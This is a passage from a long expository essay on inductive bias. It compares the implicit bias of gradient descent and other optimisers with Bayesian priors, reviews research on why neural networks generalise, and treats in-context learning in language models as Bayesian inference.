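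This agreement extends to any number of weights and any training set that the model can fit exactly. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives the general result, known since 1970, that the average prediction under a Gaussian prior, given exact data, is the exact fit with the smallest norm, using the norm that corresponds to that prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) connects gradient descent with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²)/2 to the loss. In our example the penalised solution is 5/(5 + λ) × (1, 2), which approaches (1, 2) as λ shrinks to zero.

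Changing the starting point or the units also has the same effect as changing the prior. Gradient descent from (3, 0) instead of zero leads to (3.4, 0.8), the average solution under a Gaussian prior centred on (3, 0). Changing metres to decimetres has the same effect as keeping metres and giving w₁ a prior standard deviation of 10.

Gradient descent does not determine how uncertain the matching Bayesian would be. After the training example, a Bayesian with the standard Gaussian prior predicts 1 for the new input, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With a prior ten times as wide, she would still predict 1, but with a standard deviation of about 9.

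### Where the other two fall short

The usual way to turn a norm into a prior is to give weights less probability the larger their norm. For coordinate descent this gives the Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|w₁| − |w₂|). Once we know that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the most probable weights are (0, 2.5), as they should be. But the posterior extends further on one side of that point than on the other, so averaging over it gives w₁ a mean of about 1.06. The same thing happens to sign descent with a density proportional to exp(−max(|w₁|, |w₂|)):

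| | Most probable weights predict | Posterior average predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior (gradient descent) | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace prior (coordinate descent) | 0 | 1.06 |
| Max-norm prior (sign descent) | 1.67 | 0.77 |

Both priors fail the second test, and the averages even put the two methods in the wrong order. Narrower priors come closer. A Laplace prior a tenth as wide gives an average of 0.13, but no fixed width gives exactly 0.

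Failure with one prior doesn't rule out another. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* points out that reading an L1 penalty as a Laplace prior is only one possible Bayesian interpretation. In *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, Gribonval reports that for a standard kind of noisy data, the posterior average under any prior is the solution of some penalised regression, though the penalty may differ from the one suggested by the prior's formula.

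For a single training example, sign descent does have a matching prior of another kind. This prior gives the two weights independent Cauchy distributions, which look like bell curves with very heavy tails. Doubling a Cauchy variable gives the same distribution as adding two independent copies of it, so w₁ + 2w₂ behaves like the sum of three independent Cauchy variables, one for w₁ and two for 2w₂. If the three add up to 5, each has an average of 5/3 by symmetry. The average weights are therefore (5/3, 5/3), exactly where sign descent ends. In the same way, Cauchy priors on the sum and difference of the weights give coordinate descent's (0, 2.5).

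These priors pass the second test on this example, and we can write them down without running anything. To pass the first test, they must also work on other data sets.

### More examples and other models

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, asked when the solution an optimiser reaches depends only on its starting point and how it measures steps. Gradient descent meets this condition for linear models with squared loss, because whenever it reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point, whatever the step size. Steepest descent under other norms often doesn't meet the condition. They tested it using a norm between L1 and L2 on a problem with three weights and two examples, (1, 1, 1) with the answer 1 and (1, 2, 0) with the answer 10. The solution depended on the step size, and even with tiny steps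 it was not the one with the smallest norm.

On the same data, sign descent misses the solution with the smallest max norm, which is (1, 4.5, −4.5). With very small steps from zero, it raises the first weight to about 2.58, lowers it again, and ends at about (0.33, 4.83, −4.17). For the input (1, 0, 0), it therefore predicts 0.33, while the smallest-norm solution predicts 1. Independent standard Cauchy priors give an average of −0.13, so they fail the first test as well. Coordinate descent does reach its smallest-norm solution here, but Gunasekar and colleagues note that it can fail to do so on other data.

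They found a simpler pattern in classification with exponential loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow and so never reaches a minimum. If a linear rule can separate the two classes, steepest descent under any norm approaches the separating rule with the largest margin, measured by that norm. This holds from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. For some optimisers, we therefore need to fix the loss before we can rely on the norm to predict which solution they reach.

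Changing how the model represents its weights can also change the bias. Suppose each weight is the square of an adjustable number, so the model predicts a²x₁ + b²x₂. It can still fit our original example, although its weights can no longer be negative. If a and b start at the same tiny value and we train them by gradient descent with very small steps, the weights approach (0, 2.5), the same solution that coordinate descent reached.

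Larger steps would prevent gradient descent from settling at (0, 2.5). Gradient descent is unstable at a solution if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves. The sharpness is 40 at (0, 2.5) and 20 at (5, 0), the flattest solution, so a step size between 0.05 and 0.1 makes (0, 2.5) unstable but not (5, 0). For the input (1, 0), the solution (0, 2.5) predicts 0 and (5, 0) predicts 5. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) studied this kind of model with one data point and found that the smallest-norm and flattest solutions generally differ, and that neither preference is enough on its own for the best generalisation.

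Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an example in which no norm works. The learner has to fill in a two-by-two table whose top-right and bottom-left entries are 1 and whose bottom-right entry is 0. It represents the table as a product of two or more matrices and adjusts them by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Its determinant is

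top left × bottom right − top right × bottom left.

Under their assumptions about the start, the determinant never changes sign, and it is positive for half of all random starts. When it is positive, the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries must stay larger than the product of the other two. As the learner fits the data, the second product approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so the missing top-left entry must grow without limit. Every norm of the table grows with it, although a table with 0 in the top left would fit perfectly and have a small norm.

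Meanwhile the table approaches rank one, where its rows are multiples of each other. Razin and Cohen suggest that a preference for low rank may describe the bias better. A prior could favour tables of nearly rank one, but its posterior average could not match a prediction that never settles on a value. The result doesn't depend on the entry being exactly 0. If that entry were 0.01, the missing entry would end at 100 or more from such a start.

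Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, show that on other convex losses even plain gradient descent may not end at the lowest-loss point nearest zero. In one example the loss is lowest along a half-line that starts at (0, 1) and runs to the right. The point on it nearest zero is (0, 1), but the slope first pushes the weights sideways, so with very small steps they end at about (0.19, 1). Building on this, they prove that for any reasonable penalty there is a problem on which gradient descent reaches a solution with a higher penalty than another that fits at least as well.

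Dauber and colleagues also studied stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step using one randomly drawn example. In one construction, the order of two examples determines where the weights end up, and all the endpoints fit both examples equally well. A learner who conditionalises on the two examples reaches the same posterior in either order, so no prior over the weights can account for the difference. Dauber and colleagues accept that some implicit bias always exists, but they doubt that naming a penalty explains why the algorithm generalises. In some problems, even a penalty chosen for the problem leaves a very large set of acceptable solutions, some of which could overfit on other problems.

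Later work considers more of the training procedure. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) analyses how momentum and the number of examples in each step together affect the bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it finds, as they already do when choosing an architecture.

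### Priors as descriptions of behaviour

Cognitive scientists often use "prior" more loosely, so the three tests would be too strict for them. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, writes that the prior "simply collects together all of the factors" that make a hypothesis plausible to a learner, including innate constraints, experience in other domains and limits on working memory. He adds that we can interpret many learning algorithms, including those for neural networks, as having a prior. On this view, the learner doesn't have to store a distribution anywhere, provided that the prior makes the learner's biases clear and helps us predict its behaviour.

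Griffiths supports this with a way of measuring human priors that doesn't require assuming a formula for them. In iterated learning, one person learns from some data and then produces the data for the next person. If every learner updates by Bayes' rule and samples a hypothesis from the posterior, the probability of a learner choosing a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability as the chain gets longer. Griffiths and his colleagues ran 32 chains of nine people who learned how one quantity depended on another. By the end, all the chains produced straight lines, 28 with a positive slope and four with a negative slope. This fits earlier evidence that people favour positive linear relationships.

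The method assumes that people choose hypotheses in that way. Suppose the chain were instead made of gradient-descent learners, each starting with zero weights and learning from one example produced by the previous learner. A learner with weights (1, 2) might pass on the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, and the next learner would learn the weights (1, 0). That learner might pass on the input (1, 2) with the answer 1, which would lead to the weights (0.2, 0.4). With varied inputs the weights shrink towards zero, so the chain would reveal the centre of the Gaussian prior but not its width.

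Two further projects show how such a description can be useful. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (2022) fits a Gaussian prior over functions to the predictions of a family of networks to summarise their shared biases. This prior fails the third test because somebody has to run the networks to find it, but it may still predict what similar networks will do. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) instead starts with a prior over symbolic hypotheses and trains a network to have the corresponding bias, so the prior is known before the network makes predictions. The trained network can learn from few examples, as Bayesian models do.

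Griffiths's broad use of the word is reasonable when we want to predict what a learner will do or compare it with other learners. It is less helpful for finding out what would change the learner's predictions, because it combines factors that we could alter separately. For example, when we measure in metres, gradient descent from zero and a Bayesian with the standard Gaussian prior both predict 1 for the new object, and they agree on every other data set that the model can fit exactly. If we switch to decimetres, the Bayesian converts her prior along with the data and still predicts 1, but gradient descent starts again from zero and predicts 4.81.

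## Neural networks: whether the bias is in the architecture or the training

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its units. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, usually by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. Networks that classify images often have more weights than training images, which means that many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but give different answers for new images.

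Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much such networks can fit. They used CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained each network twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. These are their results without any of the usual penalties or other aids to generalisation:

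| Network | Weights | Training images correct | New images correct | New images correct, after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 10.5% |

With random labels, the networks still matched at least 99.8% of the training labels, using the same settings and only somewhat more training time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d features each. For 10,000 examples with 1,000 features, that is only 21,000 weights.

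The networks surprisingly fitted even random labels. Their scores on new images, in the last column, are unsurprising because nobody could do better than 10% after learning from random labels. Guarantees based on the size or flexibility of the hypothesis class are useless for a class that can fit any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training reached only a small part of the class, the random labels should have caused many errors on the training images. Explicit penalties don't explain why the networks generalise well from real labels either. Adding randomly cropped copies of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's score on new images only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

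*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that guarantees based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that networks cannot generalise. A learner that admits all 256 rules on three bits can also fit any labels, but it still generalises if it ranks the rules. Networks must likewise prefer some of the functions that fit over others. The table suggests that the architecture affects this preference. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights to every patch of an image, while a fully connected one isn't told which pixels are neighbours. With the same photographs and about the same number of weights, their scores on new images differed by 33 percentage points. But the architecture could have this effect either by making some functions more common among random weights or by changing which function gradient descent finds.

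### A prior made of random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) explore the possibility that the bias is in the architecture. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Drawing the weights at random from a distribution therefore gives a prior over functions.

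Even a single unit with random weights computes some functions much more often than others. Suppose the unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. It answers yes to all four input pairs if both weights and b are 1, and also if w₁ = −1, w₂ = 2 and b = 3. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the unit answers yes to all four pairs 27.7% of the time. It copies its first input 4.8% of the time, and answers yes only when both inputs are 1 just 1.5% of the time.

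Suppose the training data are 00 with the answer no and 11 with the answer yes. Four of the unit's possible functions fit these data: copying the first input (4.8%), copying the second (4.8%), "both inputs are 1" (1.5%) and "at least one input is 1" (4.2%). For the input 10, copying the first input and "at least one input is 1" give yes, so the posterior probability of yes is 59%. If we record the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, "both" and "at least one" become equally probable, and the posterior probability of yes drops to 50%. As with metres and decimetres, the prediction depends partly on how we write down the inputs.

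Valle Pérez and his co-authors examined a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ functions on seven bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and this network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The counts fitted well with a formula in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank by frequency. Under this formula, the most common function is about 10³⁸ times as probable as the rarest. Most of this range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

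The functions that came up often were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 answers. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, with the network in place of the universal machine. Different distributions over the weights gave nearly the same result, and other measures of complexity also correlated with a function's probability. The network generalised well when the target rule was simple and badly when it was complex.

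The prior also gives a guarantee on the error. Let P(U) be the probability that randomly drawn weights fit all m training labels. If we draw a function from the prior and keep it only if it fits, its expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits divided into two classes, the limit was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. On a two-class version of CIFAR10, the limit was 48.5% and the error was 32.0%. These limits are loose, but unlike those based on the class, they are below the 50% error expected from random guessing. The 13.4% limit implies that P(U) is around 10⁻⁶²⁰. That is too small for anyone to find such a network by guessing, but it is far larger than the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, that P(U) would be if all labellings were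 equally probable.

The guarantee covers functions drawn from the prior, but the errors were measured on trained networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. On the seven-bit problem, two variants of stochastic gradient descent found functions about as often as the prior predicts, though the plain version did not reach a perfect fit.

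### Comparing training with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption on larger problems. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd, using 10,000 handwritten examples from MNIST. They then recorded how the trained network labelled 100 further images, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. They repeated this a million times from new random weights to estimate how likely training was to produce each labelling.

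They compared these estimates with the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each labelling among random networks that fit the training images. They approximated it with a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. The prior comes from untrained networks, so it is not inferred from the predictions it is supposed to explain.

The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the images on average, and the functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior mislabelled 1.61%. Labellings found by both methods made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian sample. A few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the probabilities the two methods gave each of them were usually within a factor of ten. Other architectures, data sets and optimisers gave similar results. When Mingard and colleagues added a component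 called max-pooling to a network that classified pictures of clothing, the best labelling became more probable under both methods.

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" concludes that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser makes only second-order differences. A factor of ten in a labelling's probability is small when the average labelling has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it can still matter to anyone choosing between two methods whose error rates are already low.

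In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing training with a method they called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. They reported that these networks generalised about as well as trained networks with the same loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that fit the training examples but generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are easier to find.

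Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Chiang's team had drawn each starting weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, a wider range than usual. Such large weights make a network's outputs so large that the loss is tiny once the network classifies every example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops with the boundary between the classes very close to some of the examples.

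Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network that had to tell a handwritten 0 from a 7 after seeing 16 images. They collected 2,000 networks by training and 2,000 by guessing. With the large starting weights, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed ones 82.8%. With weights on the standard scale, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the guessed ones' accuracy stayed about the same. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number scales these networks' outputs without changing their answers, so the scale of the weights makes no difference to guessing.

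This isolates the training procedure better than most comparisons do, because the change altered the predictions without changing the prior over functions. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images, and training improved almost all of them.

The same figures also support part of the volume hypothesis. A coin toss would get 50%, so the 82.8% accuracy of the networks found by guessing must come from the architecture and the way it handles these images. Training raised accuracy by another 13.5 points, so the architecture contributes more when measured in points above chance. But training also cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%, more than a fourfold reduction, so it isn't clear that either is the primary source.

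### Width, depth and the size of the experiments

If the architecture's prior decides how well a network generalises, a change to the architecture should affect guessed and trained networks in the same way. If training adds a bias of its own, trained networks may respond when guessed ones don't. Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three kinds of network and found both patterns:

| Change | Guessed networks | Trained networks |
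|---|---|---|
| More units in each layer | about the same | better |
| More layers | worse | worse, or no better |

Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to training. Random weights were as likely to fit the examples in a wide network as in a narrow one, and the random networks that did fit were about equally accurate. But gradient descent in the wider networks found solutions that kept the examples further from the dividing line. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Deeper networks were less likely to fit the examples by chance, which suggests that they compute more complex functions when their weights are random. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks can do very well with more data.

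Chiang's team compared networks with similar losses and concluded that guessed networks also improve with width. Peleg and Hein object that the adjustment used to calculate those losses does not work across networks of different widths. When they used their own adjustment, the same comparison showed the opposite trend, so they relied on average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

An optimiser can also miss good solutions that the architecture allows. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks on 400 images instead of a few dozen at most, the networks generalised well and still fitted all the training images. So the narrow networks could generalise well with the right weights, but gradient descent did not find those weights from the smaller samples. This supports Pascanu and colleagues' view that the optimiser affects the kind of solution a network finds. They argue that it can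 even change which functions a network can learn in practice.

These findings are harder to reconcile with the close agreement on 10,000 digits. Mingard's team stopped most runs as soon as the network made no training errors, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. But one of the optimisers Mingard's team used agreed with the posterior just as well when training continued for 64 passes after a perfect fit, so the stopping point cannot be the whole explanation. The amount of data may matter more. Both methods were right about 98% of the time after training on 10,000 digits, which left less room for a difference than after training on 16.

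Neither method of comparison covers the networks people normally use. Labelling images by coin toss gets all the labels right once in 65,536 attempts for 16 images and once in about four billion for 32, so guessing is feasible only with very small training sets. The Gaussian process can handle thousands of images, but Peleg and Hein object that it describes infinitely wide networks rather than real ones.

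### Weakening the preference for simple functions

The studies that compare training with sampling could not show that a preference for simplicity causes good generalisation, because they could not change that preference much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They replaced the ReLU function with tanh, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. In tanh networks, drawing the weights from a wider Gaussian distribution makes complex functions more probable.

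They returned to functions on seven bits and used networks with ten layers. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. When the target was simple, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors on the test than networks with a standard deviation of 1. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

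The networks with widely spread weights still favoured simple functions strongly. The simplest ones were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because complex functions are so much more numerous. If complexity K is roughly the length in bits of a function's compressed description, there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. Suppose each has a prior proportional to 2^(−αK). Their combined probability is then proportional to

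2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. If α is 0.9, complexity 110 is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable as complexity 10, even though any particular function of complexity 110 is far less probable than one of complexity 10. The two factors almost cancelled in the networks with a standard deviation of 1.

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. They estimated this probability for functions at each level of complexity, multiplied it by the prior for that level, and got a good approximation to the complexity of the trained networks' functions. This is stronger evidence than the difference in errors alone. The spread of the weights also determines where training starts, and the experiment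 with 0s and 7s showed that the starting point can matter even when the prior stays the same.

On real images of digits and objects, networks with more widely spread starting weights also made more errors, and they computed more complex functions before training. But the preference for simplicity helps only with data that have a simple structure. By Wolpert's theorem, the networks would do no better than the random learner on average across all functions on seven bits.

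### Wilson's soft preferences

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that none of this requires a theory special to neural networks. He proposes combining a very flexible hypothesis class with a preference bias, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Such a learner can fit random labels, but it chooses a simple solution when one fits the data. The polynomial with a penalty on its higher-degree terms, from the debate about the no-free-lunch theorem, is an example. Wilson thinks that existing guarantees that give each hypothesis a prior weight already account for this behaviour.

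In a 2025 experiment, Mingard's team discarded every seven-bit function above a certain complexity and then gradually raised the limit. Once the limit was high enough to admit the target, raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but made little difference to the networks with a strong preference for simplicity, because they rarely settled on the complex functions anyway. Their preference had almost the same effect as excluding those functions, without the risk of excluding the target.

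Wilson's account predicts that other flexible learners with suitable preferences will behave like neural networks, and some do. Gaussian processes and kernel methods, which predict from a new case's similarity to the training examples, can also memorise random labels and still generalise well from real ones. This counts against the idea that a learner needs gradient descent in a deep network to do both. But the account makes no prediction about whether guessed networks will match trained ones, since the soft preference could come from the prior, the optimiser or both, so it is compatible with everything Peleg and Hein found.

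Wilson accepts that neural networks differ from most other models in some ways, such as learning their own representation of the data. A Gaussian process uses a similarity measure fixed in advance, whereas training an ordinary network changes what its hidden units respond to, which researchers call feature learning. Mingard and colleagues expect this to help explain why networks do better than other methods on large data sets. They add that much of the recent progress in large pretrained models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces. So even if training matched the prior perfectly on handwritten digits, we could infer little about those models from that result.

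### Features that people do not recognise

Because a network learns features, the vocabulary it uses to classify cases comes partly from training. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether this vocabulary has to resemble ours. His evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. In the best-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but after a change to the pixels that people cannot see, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

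An image designed to fool one network often fools others with different architectures and training sets, and they may even give it the same wrong label. Researchers first assumed that networks make such mistakes because they have fitted accidental noise in their training images, but noise peculiar to one training set wouldn't explain why networks trained on other sets make the same mistakes.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images, with labels that looked wrong to people, and found that these networks could classify ordinary new photographs well. They also trained networks on images from which they had removed the features that people cannot recognise. These networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Both results suggest that the unrecognisable features help to predict what is in a photograph. If so, part of what the networks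 learn comes from regularities in the photographs, and neither the architecture nor the optimiser alone explains it.

Buckner connects the features Ilyas's team found with Goodman's problem. Quine's appeal to evolution may explain why certain predicates come naturally to us, but it does not show that other predicates cannot be projected. The features are neither entrenched in our language nor visually natural to us, yet what networks learned from them in one set of photographs held in another. A predicate can therefore be projectible without being entrenched or fitting our sense of similarity. Buckner notes that Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity.

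These features work only on images produced in the usual way. In ordinary photographs, the pattern that a network classifies as "gibbon" occurs with gibbons, but that connection no longer holds when somebody adds the pattern to a picture of a panda. Jackson's diner, who has seen only cooked lobsters, would make a similar mistake if she expected lobsters in the sea to be red. However, she knows that the lobsters she saw were cooked, whereas a collection of ordinary photographs contains no information about what would happen if the pattern changed and the animal did not. A feature can therefore be projectible for cases obtained in one way and not for cases obtained in another.

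Buckner warns against concluding that a feature is real because it is predictive. A predictive feature may be an artefact produced by the method of observation. For example, we can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. We also can't dismiss a feature because people don't perceive it, since some birds see differences in plumage that are invisible to us. He suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether intervening on it has the expected effects.

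His own migraines are an example. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual aura, and he had none anywhere else in the country. The aura was therefore a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the trees.

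## Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text. During this pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Users can then give the model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use a prompt with the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

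Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so whatever makes it generalise from the examples one way rather than another was there beforehand.

Prompt examples can fit two rules, just as the observed emeralds did. Suppose a prompt pairs Isaac Newton with England and Gandhi with India, and the model must then supply a country for Marie Curie. The examples fit both "country of birth" and "citizenship at death". Curie was born in Warsaw and became a French citizen, so the first rule gives Poland and the second gives France. More examples of people who never changed country wouldn't distinguish the two rules.

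### A prior learned from documents

Xie and colleagues propose that the model treats the prompt as a document and infers what kind of document it is. In their theory, every pretraining document has a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior p(θ). The concept sets the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each one. In a short biography, for instance, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. A language model that has learned the distribution of such documents perfectly must predict

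p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt), summed over the concepts θ.

This is the same calculation as averaging over three stories about how somebody filled an urn. If "country of birth" documents were three times as common in pretraining as "citizenship at death" documents, and both kinds were equally likely to produce the lines about Newton and Gandhi, the model would give Poland a probability of 75%.

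Prompts, however, don't look like the documents in the pretraining data. A prompt may jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's, where a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. Xie and colleagues prove that in-context learning can work despite these jumps. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept divided by that of the right one is roughly exp(nr), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Each jump can raise r by a limited amount, while every informative token in an example lowers it. If r is negative for all the wrong concepts, their share of the posterior shrinks to zero as n grows, and the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the right concept had a positive prior and that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly points out that the theorem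 does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about ten million tokens in all. They trained transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3, which can use all the earlier tokens when processing each new one. They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both learned in context, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. We would expect the second failure from a Bayesian who gives the new concepts a prior of zero.

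How a model learns in context depends on more than the documents it was trained on. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM predicted held-out documents about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. But with 64 examples in the prompt, the transformer answered 81% of test cases correctly, while the LSTM, with a third as many weights, answered 96% correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models. If so, the architecture helped the LSTM learn in context in a way that the pretraining loss did not measure. Reordering four examples in the prompt also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in many cases.

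### Tasks outside the pretraining set

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the models could not learn concepts missing from pretraining. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked whether this changes when pretraining includes more tasks. They trained transformers on sequences of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The eight coefficients in the sum define a task. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a Gaussian distribution, and each pretraining sequence gave up to 16 examples of one of these tasks.

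*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses two Bayesian predictors as standards of comparison, called the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor gives equal prior probability to each task used in pretraining and none to any others. The generalising predictor has a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks, which leads to ridge regression.

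A version with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose pretraining used only the slopes 0 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The prompt now gives the example x = 1, y = 2. The slope 0 misses by 2 and the slope 1 misses by 1, so the memorising predictor weights them in the ratio e⁻⁸ to e⁻² and estimates a slope of 0.998. The generalising predictor estimates 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. If the same example keeps coming, their estimates are:

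| Examples in the prompt | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.95 |

The memorising predictor always averages the slopes it knows, so no prompt can move it above 1.

Transformers pretrained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more pretraining tasks, they began to do better than that predictor on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks made a transformer more like the memorising predictor below this threshold, and more like the generalising one above it.

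The result above the threshold is surprising because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the pretraining tasks, so the transformers were moving away from the predictor that their training objective rewarded most. Raventós and colleagues also built a blurred memorising predictor, which replaces each task with a small cloud of similar ones. The transformers still beat it on new tasks, even when it used the best cloud size. This suggests that they were not just blurring together tasks that were too numerous to store precisely.

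Their title calls this learning "non-Bayesian", which is true only relative to a prior set by how often each task occurred in pretraining. Above the threshold, the transformers' predictions closely match those of a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior. That prior isn't a record of task frequencies, because the pretraining tasks all came from a finite list and the transformers treated tasks outside it as possible.

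The list alone can't explain that, and Raventós and colleagues shifted the threshold without changing the Gaussian distribution the list was drawn from. Increasing weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. So for some numbers of tasks, whether a transformer extends the examples in a prompt to a new slope depends on its training procedure and size.

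### A choice between two priors

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two kinds of behaviour in regression, in classification and in a task with urns. In the urn task, a transformer is given a sequence of balls drawn with replacement from one urn in a fixed set. The memorising predictor infers which urn in the set the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor ignores the set, counts the balls of each type, and adds one to every count. With two types, this gives the formula (R + 1)/(R + W + 2) for an urn filled with a random p.

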